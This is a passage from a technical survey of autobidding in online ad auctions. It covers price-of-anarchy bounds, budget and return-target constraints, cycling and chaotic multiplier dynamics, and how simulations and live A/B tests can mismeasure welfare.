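Unlike the second-price proof, this one depends on equilibrium. An agent that bids too low by mistake may win less than it would by bidding truthfully, and then the first half of the argument fails. The bound also assumes that agents can bid differently in each auction. Restricting them to one multiplier can make the first-price results much better or much worse, depending on whether the agents have budgets.

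Liaw and colleagues also show that the price of anarchy is at least 2, even with two bidders, in any deterministic auction where the highest bidder wins and prices rise without limit as bids rise. Their proof uses a variant of the two-slot example. With many bidders, randomised auctions that treat all bidders alike and use only their bids cannot do better than 2 either. Auctions with a price of anarchy below 2 therefore use randomisation among few bidders or extra information about values.

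### When some bidders care about money left over

Some advertisers still bid by hand, and some agents maximise utility rather than value. In a second-price auction, mixing utility maximisers with value maximisers leaves the bound at 2. Utility maximisers bid their value and never pay more than they gain, so each line of the proof still holds.

In a first-price auction, a mixed population has a worse bound than either type alone. The price of anarchy is about 1.16 with only utility maximisers and 2 with only value maximisers. Deng and colleagues prove that with both it is 1/0.457, or about 2.188, which is often printed as 2.18.

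A small market shows how the mixture increases the welfare loss. Slot A is worth 0.547 to a value maximiser and nothing to anyone else. Slot B is worth 1 to a utility maximiser and nothing to the value maximiser. The value maximiser gets A for free and spends its slack on B. It bids 0 on B 16% of the time and otherwise bids a random amount up to 0.84, with probability 0.16/(1 − b) of bidding at most b.

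If the utility maximiser bids b for slot B, it gains 1 − b whenever it wins, and its average gain is 0.16 for any bid from 0 to 0.84, so it has no reason to bid more than 0. At a bid of 0, with ties going to the bidder who values the slot more, it wins B only 16% of the time. The value maximiser pays 0.547 on average, which uses up its slack exactly. Expected welfare is 0.547 + 0.16 = 0.707 and the best possible welfare is 1.547, so the ratio of best to expected welfare is 2.188.

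If the bidder for B had also been a value maximiser, it would have bid 0.84, won B every time and still paid less than B's value. A utility maximiser bids less because it weighs the price against the value of winning. The value maximiser can therefore outbid it for B at an average payment of 0.547, although B is worth 1. In general, if the first bidder bids 0 with probability t, the ratio is (2 − t + t ln t)/(1 + t ln t). This is largest at t ≈ 0.16, and Deng and colleagues show that no market of this kind does worse.

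Hybrid agents fall between the two types. Colini-Baldeschi, Klumper and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothness Meets Autobidding*, call the fraction of the payment that such an agent subtracts its payment sensitivity. It is 0 for a value maximiser and 1 for a utility maximiser. Their first-price bound depends on the highest sensitivity in the population:

| Highest payment sensitivity | Bound on the price of anarchy |
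|---|---|
| up to 0.79 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.10 |
| 1 | 2.19 |

Agents can care about money quite a lot before the guarantee gets any worse. A separate bound applies when every agent is fairly sensitive to money. The ratio is at most 1.75 if the lowest sensitivity is 0.8, and at most 1.58 if all agents are utility maximisers.

That last figure is higher than the 1.16 above because it covers a broader class of outcomes, called coarse correlated equilibria. In these, the agents' bids can be random and correlated, as long as no agent would do better on average by committing in advance to some other way of bidding. This class matters because the average behaviour of many learning algorithms approaches it, even if their bids never settle. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues also allow values that overlap, for instance when a second ad shown to the same person is worth less than the first.

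These bounds do not depend on how common each type of agent is. A single utility maximiser among a thousand agents changes the first-price guarantee from 2 to 2.19, because the theorem must hold even when that bidder accounts for most of the value. If utility maximisers account for very little of a platform's value, the change in the guarantee matters little in practice.

### Several slots in one auction

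In a generalised second-price auction, value maximisers with RoS constraints can lose almost all of the achievable value. Suppose a search page has two slots, and the lower one gets 1% as many clicks as the top one. The top slot is worth $100 to an insurer and $1 to a toy shop. The toy shop bids $150. The insurer bids $0 and gets the lower slot for free. The toy shop pays the next bid, which is $0. To take the top slot, the insurer would have to pay $150 for $100 of value, so it stays in the lower one. Total value is $1 + $1 = $2, when it could have been $100.01.

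The insurer's bid of 0 would be plainly inferior if there were only one slot, but with several slots a low bid can make sense, because a cheap lower slot may leave more slack for other auctions than an expensive top slot. Deng and colleagues (2023) prove that the ratio has no upper limit even if agents avoid plainly inferior bids. Under the same assumption, VCG keeps its bound of 2.

The worst-case loss depends on how steeply clicks fall from one slot to the next. If the lower slot gets 80% as many clicks as the top one, the same bids yield $81 out of a possible $100.80, a ratio of 1.24. Deng and colleagues derive a bound from the whole sequence of click ratios and find that smoother declines give better guarantees. They consider the extreme case unlikely in practice because it requires a second slot that gets almost no clicks relative to the first. A platform can check this by measuring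 its own click ratios.

The bound returns to 2 if agents bid uniformly with multipliers of at least 1. *Autobidding Equilibria in Sponsored Shopping* (Dütting, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a harder setting, in which a retailer can win several slots on one results page with different products. The price of a slot is the next bid from a different retailer, so no retailer bids against itself.

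This pricing rule creates a difficulty for the proof. If a retailer's weak product took the place of its own strong product, the displaced product would not set any price, and line 2 would fail. Uniform bidding rules this out because a retailer's products keep their correct order among themselves. For the first k slots on the page, whatever k is, the products that wrongly appear and the products they displace therefore belong to different retailers. The displaced products' bids then push up the prices, and welfare plus revenue is again at least OPT. (When several allocations are optimal, the proof has to choose the right one for comparison.)

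Dütting and colleagues give an example in which the ratio approaches 2. In a version with ten equally good slots, one retailer has a product worth 10 and nine products worth 0.01 each, and its rival has ten products worth 1 each. The first retailer uses a multiplier of 100, so its weak products bid 1 and tie with the rival's. If it wins the ties, it takes all ten slots and pays 10 for a value of 10.09. The slack from its best product covers the losses on the other nine. The best allocation is worth 19, so the ratio is 1.88.

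### Budgets

When bidders have budgets, the worst-case loss depends on what the outcome is compared with. Suppose n bidders compete for one slot, and each values it at n dollars but has a budget of $1. Liquid welfare caps each bidder's value at their budget, so whoever wins adds only $1. A lottery that gives each bidder a 1/n chance of winning gives each an expected value of $1, for a total of n dollars. If the cap applies to expected value, every auction that picks a single winner without randomizing is n times worse than the lottery.

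Liaw, Mehta and Zhu (2023) use this example in *Efficiency of Non-Truthful Auctions in Auto-bidding with Budget Constraints* to show that first-price auctions have a price of anarchy of n when value maximisers have both budgets and RoS constraints. They also show that it drops to 2 if no single slot is worth more to a bidder than its entire budget, or if the benchmark is the best allocation that does not use lotteries. Campaigns that buy thousands of impressions at a few cents each easily meet the first condition. The figure of n therefore results mainly from the choice of benchmark, at least when agents can bid separately for each slot.

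Kroll, Schäfer and Tsikiridis (2026), in *Tight Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Auctions with Budgets*, study a different kind of bidder, one that maximises utility and has a budget but no return target. In their model, budgets limit expected spending, and the bounds hold for coarse correlated equilibria.

| Format | With budgets | Without budgets |
|---|---|---|
| First-price | 2.188 | 1.582 |
| Second-price | 2 | 2 |
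| Generalised second-price | 2.582 | 2.310 |

For first-price auctions, the proof considers a bidder who switches to bidding a random fraction of its value, up to a maximum of 1 − e^(−1/μ), where μ is a number that the proof is free to choose. The price of anarchy is then at most the larger of two terms:

1/(μ(1 − e^(−1/μ))) and 1 + 1/(1 − e^(−1/μ)).

The first term applies to bidders whose winnings are worth less than their budget, and the second to bidders for whom the value of their winnings has reached their budget. A bidder at its budget already adds as much to liquid welfare as it can, which accounts for the 1 in the second term, but its payments may also have displaced others. Setting μ to about 0.543 makes both terms equal to 2.188. Without budgets, the 1 disappears from the second term, and μ = 1 gives 1.582.

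The 2.188 figure matches the bound for mixed populations, probably for a related reason. A utility maximiser whose slots are worth far more than its budget will spend the whole budget if it has to, much as a value maximiser would. It can then be the aggressive bidder in the worst case, while bidders with money to spare bid less aggressively.

The first-price bound requires no assumption about overbidding, because a bidder who overbids and wins pays its full bid. The other two bounds assume that bidders do not overbid on average, meaning that the most a bidder could have paid for its winning bids does not, in expectation, exceed its liquid welfare. Without this condition, the ratio can be unbounded even in a single second-price auction.

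This condition excludes overbidding out of slack. In the two-slot example, bidder 1's winning bids add up to 12.1 for a total value of 1.1. The bound of 2.582 therefore gives no guarantee for a platform whose agents are value maximisers with return targets, and it does not contradict the unbounded ratio for such agents. It also covers only a single auction in which each bidder places one bid per click, whereas the first-price result covers many auctions at once.

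The choice of equilibrium also affects the figure. Kroll and colleagues cite an earlier result by Voudouris, who found that the generalised second-price auction with budgets has a price of anarchy of exactly 2, or a loss of at most 50%, when each bidder settles on one fixed bid. Allowing random and linked bids raises the figure to 2.582, or a loss of at most 61%.

### The bounds side by side

In this table, "value" stands for value maximisers and "utility" for utility maximisers. Value maximisers have RoS constraints in every row.

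| Format | Bidders | Price of anarchy | Conditions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | Value | 2 | No bids below value | Aggarwal and colleagues, 2019 |
| Second-price | Value and utility | 2 | No bids below value | Deng and colleagues, 2022, citing earlier work |
| First-price | Value | 2 | Separate bids for each slot | Liaw and colleagues, 2022 |
| First-price | Value and utility | 2.188 | Separate bids for each slot | Deng and colleagues, 2022 |
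| First-price | Hybrid, sensitivity up to 0.79 | 2 | Includes coarse correlated equilibria | Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues |
| First-price | Value, with budgets | n bidders: n | 2 if no slot is worth more than a budget | Liaw and colleagues, 2023 |
| Generalised second-price | Value | No limit | Better if clicks fall gradually | Deng and colleagues, 2023 |
| Sponsored shopping (generalised second-price or VCG) | Value | 2 | Uniform bidding, multipliers of at least 1 | Dütting and colleagues |
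| First-price | Utility, with budgets | 2.188 | Includes coarse correlated equilibria | Kroll and colleagues |
| Generalised second-price | Utility, with budgets | 2.582 | As above, and no overbidding on average | Kroll and colleagues |

### What a platform can infer from a worst-case ratio

A price of anarchy of 2 guarantees that a market loses at most half of the optimal welfare, but it doesn't estimate the actual loss. The guarantee is useful because nobody can test the system in every situation, though the second-price proof shows how unusual a market has to be to lose half.

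For OPT to equal 2W, three conditions must hold. Every slot that goes to its rightful winner must be free, so that its whole value becomes slack. Every other slot must go to a bidder that has no use for it, at a price equal to the rightful winner's full value. And the agents must spend all their slack on such slots. Ordinary competition makes the first condition hard to meet. If agents pay 60 cents per dollar of value for the slots they rightfully win, their slack is at most 40% of that value. Overpayments elsewhere cannot exceed the slack, so the ratio of OPT to W is at most 1.4 and the loss is at most 29%.

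A platform can usually tighten the limit on its loss further by adding up overpayments. Suppose its second-price auctions produce $100 million of value in a month, and that on the slots where winners overpaid, they paid $6 million more than the slots were worth to them. The best possible welfare is then at most $106 million, so the platform has lost at most 5.7% of it. But if many campaigns are short of budget, their low bids don't reflect what they would have gained from the slots they lost, and this calculation can miss part of the loss in plain value.

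Comparing formats by their worst cases is riskier. The ratios of 2 and 2.188 for mixed populations come from different markets, each built to make one format perform badly, so they don't show which format would lose less with a given set of advertisers. The generalised second-price auction has no bound for value maximisers, yet it lost only a fifth of the value in the example with gradually falling clicks. Similarly, a change to the auction that lowers the price of anarchy from 2 to 1.5 improves the guarantee, but may leave welfare in a particular market unchanged or even reduce it. Determining the effect in that market requires simulations or live tests.

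The benchmark may also be higher than a real platform can reach. Aggarwal and colleagues compare the equilibrium with OPT, in which a central planner assigns every slot directly, without having to set prices or do the best possible for each advertiser separately. A real platform has promised each advertiser an agent that works for that advertiser. Some of the gap between equilibrium and OPT may be impossible to close while keeping this promise, so a platform that measures a 10% shortfall should not assume that it can recover all of it.

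## Checking what happens when bidding algorithms keep adjusting

Most of the bounds above describe markets at equilibrium, but bidding agents keep changing their multipliers. Because finding an equilibrium is PPAD-hard, no fast algorithm is likely to reach one in every market. An equilibrium bound is therefore useful only if the agents' adjustments end near an equilibrium, or if the bound also holds while they adjust.

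### How agents adjust

An agent with a return target raises its multiplier when it has slack and lowers it when it has paid more than it won:

new multiplier = old multiplier + step size × (value won − payment).

Suppose agent 1 values slot A at 2 and slot B at 1, while agent 2 values A at 1 and B at 2. Both slots are sold in second-price auctions every round, the step size is 0.5, and agent 1 starts with a somewhat higher multiplier.

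| Round | Multipliers (agent 1, agent 2) | Winner of A, B | Slack (agent 1, agent 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50, 1.00 | 1, 2 | 1.00, 0.50 |
| 2 | 2.00, 1.25 | 1, 2 | 0.75, 0 |
| 3 | 2.38, 1.25 | 1, 2 | 0.75, −0.38 |
| 4 | 2.75, 1.06 | 1, 1 | −0.19, 0 |

Agent 1's high multiplier makes B expensive for agent 2, while agent 2's low multiplier keeps A cheap for agent 1. By round 4, agent 1 can take both slots. It keeps them in nearly every later round, and total value drops from 4 to 3.

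For budgets, a common rule adjusts the penalty μ instead. The agent bids its value divided by (1 + μ) and updates

new μ = old μ + step size × (payment − average budget per auction),

with μ never below zero. Suppose an agent values every slot at $4, can spend $1 per auction on average, and always faces a rival bid of $3. With a step size of 0.1, it wins the first two auctions with bids of $4 and $3.33, which raises μ to 0.4. Its next bid, $2.86, loses. From then on it repeats the same three bids forever: $3.08 wins, $2.67 loses and $2.86 loses. The agent never settles on a bid, yet it spends $3 every three auctions, exactly its budget.

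### Markets that cycle

In *Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems* (2024), Paes Leme, Piliouras and colleagues study the rule for return targets in the limit where agents adjust continuously. They prove that two agents always reach an equilibrium if their multipliers stay bounded and each slot is a tiny part of the market. However, that equilibrium may be inefficient. In the two-slot market above, the efficient equilibrium has both multipliers at 2, but any small difference between the agents leads them to one of two stable outcomes where a single agent takes both slots.

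With three agents, the multipliers may never settle. Suppose the agents form a ring, and each values its favourite slot at 2 and the next agent's favourite at 1. If agent 1 raises its multiplier, agent 2 pays more for its favourite slot, loses slack and bids lower. Agent 3's favourite then gets cheaper, so agent 3 gains slack and bids higher. This raises the price of agent 1's favourite, so agent 1 has to cut its multiplier, and the process repeats. In simulations with slightly random values, Paes Leme and colleagues found that runs from different starting points all ended in the same cycle.

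The number of agents in the ring matters because each link reverses the direction of the change. A ring of five also cycles. A ring of four settles, with every other agent at a high multiplier and the rest at low ones. In three linked rings of three agents each, the multipliers followed a regular pattern that never exactly repeated.

These swings do not always waste value. If values are fixed at 2 and 1, an agent takes its neighbour's favourite slot only when its multiplier is more than twice the neighbour's. Smaller swings change what agents pay but not who wins.

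First-price auctions remove the cycles, at least under uniform bidding. An agent with multiplier m then pays m times the value it wins, so its slack is (1 − m) times that value. The rule raises m when it is below 1 and lowers it when it is above 1. Every multiplier therefore approaches 1 in any market, and each slot goes to the bidder who values it most. Moving only part of the way to first-price auctions may also help. In a simulated market of two linked rings, the multipliers settled when the price was a weighted average of the winner's bid and the second-highest bid, with a weight of about 15% or more on the winner's bid. But uniform bidding can be suboptimal in first-price auctions, so advertisers may have reason to switch to agents that bid differently. For agents with budgets, Aggarwal and colleagues cite a 2007 proof by Borgs and co-authors that uniform bids converge in first-price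 auctions if the agents add small random changes to them.

### Chaos

A cycle is at least predictable. In a chaotic system, the quantities stay within bounds, but tiny differences between two starting points grow until knowing one path is almost no help in predicting the other.

*Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* establishes a link to Chua's circuit, an electronic circuit with three changing quantities that is a standard example of chaos. The paper designs a market in which three agents' multipliers imitate these quantities. One obstacle is that quantities in the circuit can push each other up, while a higher multiplier in a second-price auction mostly pushes other agents down by raising their prices. The design therefore gives an agent with multiplier m a mirror agent with multiplier m′. The mirror agent's values and reserve prices are chosen so that its slack is

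λ × (3 − m − m′).

Its multiplier then moves towards 3 − m, and a larger λ makes it track that value more closely. When m rises, m′ falls, so slots priced by the mirror agent's bids get cheaper for a third agent. That agent can then bid higher, which means a rise in one multiplier can cause a rise in another. Another set of slots, with carefully spaced reserve prices, reproduces the circuit's nonlinear part.

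The paper proves that markets of this kind can imitate the circuit's equations as closely as desired. The evidence that the imitation is chaotic comes from simulations. In one, the gap between neighbouring paths grew about 2.7-fold every seven units of time. Agents adjust continuously in this market, so large steps cannot be causing the chaos. The market is purpose-built, though, so the result shows that chaos is possible but not that it is common on ad platforms.

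Large steps can produce chaos in a much simpler market. Suppose both agents in the two-slot market now start with the same multiplier m. Each wins its favourite slot, worth 2, and pays m. Each then updates its multiplier to m × e^(η(2 − m)), where η is the step size.

| Round | η = 0.5 | η = 1.10 | η = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.65 | 3.00 | 4.48 |
| 3 | 1.97 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
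| 4 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 1.85 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.32 |
| 6 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 1.44 |

With the smallest step size, the agents' multiplier settles at 2. With the middle one it alternates between 1 and 3, and with the largest it follows no visible pattern. If the agents in the last column start at 1.01 instead of 1, their multiplier in round 12 is 4.11 instead of 2.84.

For step sizes of about 1.61 or more, the paper proves that this market has a cycle of length three. By a theorem of Li and Yorke, it then also has cycles of every other length, and uncountably many starting points whose paths repeatedly come close together and separate again. The example is fragile because both agents must start at exactly the same multiplier. Preventing multipliers from falling below 1 replaces the chaos with a cycle of length two.

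### Welfare guarantees without convergence

The second-price proof above needs no equilibrium, only agents that never bid below value and that meet their return targets. The update rule takes care of the targets. Each change in a multiplier is the step size times the slack, so an agent's total slack over any period is

(final multiplier − initial multiplier) ÷ step size.

If multipliers stay bounded, average slack per round approaches zero as the number of rounds grows. Average revenue can then exceed average welfare by at most an amount that shrinks to zero, and average welfare is at least half of the optimum. This holds even if the multipliers are chaotic.

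Budgets complicate the argument because agents short of money bid below value. Three papers deal with this case. *Budget Pacing in Repeated Auctions* (Gaitonde, Li and colleagues, 2022) covers budgets alone, and *Autobidders with Budget and ROI Constraints* (Lucier, Pattathil and colleagues, 2023) adds return targets. *Liquid Welfare Guarantees for No-Regret Learning in Sequential Budgeted Auctions* (Fikioris and Tardos, 2022) allows many kinds of algorithm but only first-price auctions. Each factor in the table is the best possible liquid welfare divided by the liquid welfare achieved, apart from an error that matters less as the number of auctions grows.

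| Source | Factor | Auctions | Required behaviour | Values over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaitonde and colleagues | 2 | First-price, second-price, generalised second-price | All agents use the budget rule or a close variant | Independent draws from one distribution |
| Lucier and colleagues | 2 | The same | All agents use one specific rule for both constraints | Independent draws from one distribution |
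| Fikioris and Tardos | 2.41 or more | First-price | Each agent does nearly as well as with its best fixed multiplier, or within a known factor of that | Arbitrary |

Agents that spend their whole budgets add as much to liquid welfare as they can. For any other agent, Gaitonde and colleagues divide the auctions into those where μ is zero and stretches where μ is positive.

A stretch begins and ends with μ close to zero, so the rises and falls in μ roughly cancel. Since μ rises with overspending and falls with underspending, the agent must have spent about its average budget per auction over the stretch. It never bids above value, so it has won at least that much value. Because of the budget cap, the best allocation could not have added more than that on average.

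When μ is zero, the agent bids its full value, so revenue covers the value of any slot it wrongly loses, as in the second-price proof. Combining both kinds of auction again gives a factor of 2.

This proof works only if values in one auction are independent of those in earlier auctions. Otherwise, an agent's best slots might cluster in periods when it bids low, and the best allocation could gain far more in those periods than the average budget. Real demand varies with the hour and the season, so the assumption holds only roughly.

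When agents have return targets as well as budgets, Lucier and colleagues' agent keeps one penalty for each constraint, bids according to the larger one, and updates both after every auction. Suppose an agent with a target of $1 per click and a maximum bid of $2 starts by bidding $1. If it wins a click for $0.60 and the step size is 0.1, the return penalty then allows a bid of $1.04. The agent can bid above its target only after it has built up slack, so it always meets its return target, not just on average. Only the budget penalty can push a bid below the target. The argument about stretches applies to auctions where that happens, and in the others, revenue again covers the loss.

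Both results require every agent to use a particular kind of rule, which is plausible when the platform runs the agents but less so when outside firms do. A simpler requirement is that each agent has low regret, meaning that no fixed multiplier would have served it much better, but in second-price auctions this does not prevent a large loss of liquid welfare. Suppose two utility maximisers value each of 1,000 slots at $1, with budgets of $10 and $1,000. The poorer one always bids $1 and the richer one always bids $0. The poorer one wins every slot for free, but its budget caps its contribution to liquid welfare at $10, when $1,000 was possible. The richer one has no regret, because any slot it won would have cost $1, its full value. The budget rule excludes this outcome, since an agent that spends nothing ends up bidding its full value.

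In a first-price auction, the poorer bidder would have to pay its own bids and run out of money after ten slots. This is why Fikioris and Tardos can work with regret alone. They ask what a utility maximiser would have gained by bidding a fixed fraction of its value, here about 0.71. If this strategy would have used up the budget, each dollar would have bought at least $1.41 of value, for a gain of about 41% of the budget. If money would have been left over, the agent would have gained a lot unless prices were high, and high prices mean high revenue. An agent with low regret must have done nearly as well, which leads to the factor of 2.41.

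No algorithm can guarantee low regret when values and rival bids are arbitrary. Fikioris and Tardos's algorithm guarantees only a fraction of the gain from the best fixed multiplier. If an agent's average budget per auction is a quarter of the highest possible slot value, that fraction is a quarter. Their formula then guarantees welfare only within a factor of about 4.7 of the optimum, which allows a loss of up to 79%.

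A bidding algorithm that works better for one agent may also lower welfare across the market. In simulations based on data from Microsoft's Bing, Gaitonde and colleagues compared their rule with Adam, a standard optimisation method. Regret grew more slowly with Adam, but liquid welfare was lower.

### Why averages can hold while agents swing

In the chaotic column of the table above, each agent's payment for a slot worth 2 ranges from 0.11 to 4.48. An advertiser looking only at round 2 would see less than half of its required return. Total value is still 4, the maximum, in every round because the two multipliers move together and never change the order of the bids. Each agent's payments also average 2 in the long run because its multiplier stays bounded.

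The general guarantees similarly track total value and total money, regardless of which agent wins in which round, so they do not protect individual advertisers. In the first two-slot example, agent 2 ends up with almost nothing, although the market still produces three-quarters of the possible value.

Swings can themselves also reduce the value an agent wins. *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* gives an example with a single agent that bids on many small, equally valuable slots with evenly spread reserve prices. With multiplier m, the agent wins a total value of m and pays m²/2. A small step size leads it to a multiplier of 2 and a value of 2. With a step size of 3, the multiplier jumps between 0 and 2.67 and averages 1.33, so the agent wins a third less value on average. It overpays for expensive slots in some rounds and misses cheap ones in others.

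### What an operator should monitor

The range over which each agent's multiplier oscillates shows how unstable it is, but the ratio between the multipliers of agents competing for the same slots is a better indicator of lost value. To look for the cause, an operator can halve the step size in a simulation or a small test. If the swings shrink sharply, the steps were probably too large. If they persist, the cause may be the structure of the market or real changes in demand. The software's design can also cause swings. Balseiro and colleagues warn that passing bids from a return service to a separate budget service can make the two feedback loops unstable.

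In Lucier and colleagues' experiments, 16 agents with identical constraints competed in 9,000 auctions under twelve different settings. Multipliers did not always settle, but liquid welfare was similar for every algorithm tested, including two naive ones that badly broke budgets or return targets, so welfare figures alone would not have revealed these violations. Operators should therefore track each campaign's cumulative spending and return, and report how many campaigns miss their targets by more than, say, 5%, because an average can hide large misses. With the additive rule, they can also check the accounts against the multiplier. If it falls by 0.5 at a step size of 0.01, the agent has paid $50 more than the value it recorded. A different figure in the accounts points to a cap, a software fault or predictions that do not match actual sales.

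Welfare should be averaged over a period that covers several full cycles of the slowest swings. For liquid welfare, the budget cap should apply to each advertiser's total value for the period, because capping each round separately would undercount advertisers who win in bursts. Average welfare can be steady but below the maximum, as in the two-slot market that settles at 3 out of a possible 4. Operators can check for this by running simulations from several sets of starting multipliers. If the long-run averages differ, the market has more than one stable outcome, and the current one may not be the best.

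## Measuring the loss in simulations and live tests

Measuring how much value a market loses requires comparing what its agents achieve with the best allocation of the same slots. A simulation can make that comparison directly, but a live test can only compare one group of agents with another. The live test's results are misleading if the groups affect each other, as they do when they bid in the same auctions.

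### A procedure for simulations

1. Fix the values. Use the same slots, and the same predicted value of each slot to each advertiser, in every run. Otherwise better predictions could pass for better bidding.
2. Compute the best allocation offline, ignoring bids and prices.
3. Let all agents bid at once for a full budget period, each adjusting to the others. Repeat this from several sets of starting multipliers.
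4. Divide the liquid welfare of the best allocation by the liquid welfare that the agents achieved.
5. Next to that ratio, report revenue, breaches of budgets and return targets, and each advertiser's results.

With budgets, finding the best allocation becomes a linear program:

maximise Σᵢ Lᵢ

subject to Lᵢ ≤ Bᵢ and Lᵢ ≤ Σⱼ vᵢⱼxᵢⱼ for each advertiser i,

and Σᵢ xᵢⱼ ≤ 1 for each slot j.

Here Lᵢ is advertiser i's liquid welfare, and xᵢⱼ is the share of slot j that it gets, which cannot be negative. With 48 advertisers and 500,000 slots, the program has 24 million shares to choose, but there is a shortcut. Give each advertiser a weight βᵢ between 0 and 1. The best possible liquid welfare is then at most

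Σⱼ maxᵢ (βᵢvᵢⱼ) + Σᵢ (1 − βᵢ)Bᵢ,

and with the right weights the two are equal. A search over 48 numbers is therefore enough, and even poorly chosen weights give a valid upper limit. In the earlier example, the shoe shop values each slot at $100, its whole budget, and the bank values neither at more than $70. Weights of 0.7 for the shop and 1 for the bank give $70 + $70 + 0.3 × $100 = $170, which is exactly the best liquid welfare.

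Results for individual advertisers are much less stable than totals, so they need repeated runs, since a bad result in a single run may be due to chance. Li and Tang (2022), in *Vulnerabilities of Single-Round Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding*, simulated second-price auctions with realistic bidding data and agents with return targets. They randomly moved every advertiser's target cost per conversion up or down by 1% and let the market settle again. Total revenue differed by only 0.15% between the best and worst runs, but about 3% of the individual results changed by more than 20%.

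### Why replaying old bids hides the harm

An easier test replays a log of past auctions, giving one advertiser the new algorithm while keeping its rivals' bids as recorded. This can help a single advertiser choose an algorithm, but it misleads a platform that plans to give the algorithm to everyone.

In the earlier market, bidder 1 used its slack from slot A to take slot B from bidder 2. Suppose both agents had a multiplier of 1 in the log, so total value was 2, and the new algorithm raises an agent's multiplier whenever it has slack. In a replay that changes only bidder 1's algorithm, bidder 1 wins both slots and its value rises from 1 to 1.1. In a replay that changes only bidder 2's, bidder 2 still wins B, worth 1. Both results include slot B, so adding them gives 2.1, an apparent gain of 5%, although the whole market is worth only 2. If both agents use the algorithm at the same time and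 can raise their multipliers above 10, total value falls to 1.1.

The replays show a gain of 5% when the actual result is a loss of 45%. If the total number of slots won across all the replays exceeds the number of slots in the log, the replays have assigned some slots to more than one advertiser.

### How live tests mislead

A live A/B test applies a change to a random treatment group and compares it with a control group. The comparison is valid only if neither group affects the other. In ad auctions, the groups can affect each other by competing in the same auctions, drawing on the same budgets or sharing an agent.

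*Randomization and The Pernicious Effects of Limited Budgets on Auction Experiments* (Basse, Azari Soufiani and Lambert, 2016) gives an example of the first problem. Four advertisers compete in a first-price auction. Each would bid $5 under the old rules and $6 under the new ones, so launching the new rules would raise revenue by $1. The test assigns each bidder to a group by a coin flip. If at least one bidder is in the treatment group, a treated bidder wins and pays $6, and the control bidders pay nothing. Subtracting the control group's payments from the treatment group's gives $5.31 on average, more than five times the true effect. Assigning whole auctions to one group or the other avoids this, because treated and control bidders then never compete in the same auction.

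The groups can still affect each other through a shared budget. In *Trustworthy Online Marketplace Experimentation with Budget-split Design*, Liu, Mao and Kang (2020) of LinkedIn describe an advertiser that spends its whole $100 budget at $20 per impression. If half the users get better-matched ads, the advertiser may buy four impressions in that half and one in the other. The test then shows $80 of spending against $20, even though giving all users better-matched ads would leave the total at $100. Liu and colleagues solve this by splitting each campaign's budget between the groups, here into $50 for each half of the users. *A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising* compares the result to two parallel ad markets.

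Sharing a budget between the treatment and control groups can also hide a real effect. Basse and colleagues simulated changes to the throttling rules that decide which auctions an advertiser skips. When both groups drew on the same budget, the estimated effect on revenue was about zero, whatever the true effect. Giving each group its own budget removed nearly all of this bias.

Agents with return targets complicate live tests further, because an agent that bids in both halves can overpay in one and make up for it in the other. In one simulation by Li and Tang, the treatment raised each bid by 5% of the bidder's value. It hardly changed revenue when applied to every auction, but a test that applied it to only some auctions could show a revenue loss of more than 1%. Li and Tang suggest giving each advertiser a separate agent in each half, though this is guaranteed to work only if the halves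 are alike and the market has a single equilibrium. They also suggest checking that the ratio of revenue to welfare is close to 1 in both halves, as it should be if return targets bind.

The natural way to test a change to the bidding agents is to apply it to a random half of the advertisers, which makes the two versions compete. Li and Tang simulated this with 200 bidders, 100 for each version of a standard feedback controller. The table shows one of their three comparisons.

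| | Revenue | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test, half the bidders on each version | +13.49% | +13.36% |
| True effect, all bidders on the new version | −0.29% | −0.31% |
| Corrected test | −0.24% | −0.30% |

The new version looked 13% better mainly because its users won auctions that the control group would otherwise have won. In the corrected test, the platform adds the same amount to every bid from the treatment group. It chooses that amount so that each group would have won its fair share of the previous 1,000 auctions. The corrected test gave the right direction of change for revenue and welfare in all three comparisons, though the markets were synthetic and the correction changes which ads people see during the test.

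A platform can also alternate the whole market between the old and new versions. *SERP Interference Network and Its Applications in Search Advertising* (2025) describes this as a standard solution, but notes that advertisers cannot control how long a search engine takes to apply a change. Multipliers also carry over from one period to the next, so each period must be long enough for the agents to readjust. A platform can instead run tests in separate submarkets. *Interference Among First-Price Pacing Equilibria* (2024) finds that some bias remains because some advertisers buy in several submarkets at once.

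No experimental design is best in every setting. *Choosing Online Experiment Designs under Interference in Ads, Recommendations, and Member-Experience Systems* (Shekhar and Howard, 2026) scored six designs by their worst case over 81 combinations of possible spillovers. Randomising users performed best on one advertising dataset, switching over time on a recommendation dataset and randomising clusters on another. The interference was partly simulated and the authors chose the weights, so the rankings are only illustrative. A platform that runs all the agents can probably do best by splitting auctions, budgets and agents together. An outside bidding firm cannot do this because it does not control the other bidders.

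### The 2018 Alibaba trial

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sponsored Search Real-time Bidding* (Zhao, Qiu and colleagues, 2018) reports an early live trial, run with a few agents and with many. The researchers trained one agent for each ad in Alibaba's search auctions. Every hour, the agent chose a multiplier, and its bids were the predicted conversion rate times that multiplier. The researchers compared purchase value per unit of advertising cost with the result under Alibaba's existing method, which set bids by keyword.

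The agents raised purchases per cost by 35.04% with ten ads that shared no keywords, but by only 6.29% with 1,000 ads that competed with one another. A second version, in which each agent's reward also included the results of all the agents, raised the measure by 13.01% on the 1,000 ads.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that competition explains the drop from 35.04% in the ten-ad test to 6.29% in the 1,000-ad test. It may well be part of the reason, but the tests also differ in other ways. Ten ads are a small sample, and their results ranged from −9.79% to +65.19%. Their unweighted average is about 29.3%, so the published 35.04% is presumably weighted. The ten ads also faced competition from other advertisers, though not from each other. The 1,000-ad test took place on 5 February 2018, but the paper gives no date for the ten-ad test.

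The comparison between 6.29% and 13.01% is more informative because both versions bid for the same 1,000 ads on the same day. Purchases per cost can rise because a larger share of clicks lead to purchases or because clicks get cheaper. With separate rewards, the conversion rate rose by 3.12% and the cost per click fell by 3.36%, so about half the gain came from cheaper clicks. With the shared reward, the conversion rate rose by 12.62% and the cost per click fell by 0.74%. Nearly all of the extra gain came from clicks that were more likely to lead to a purchase, as one would expect if the agents had divided the slots better among themselves.

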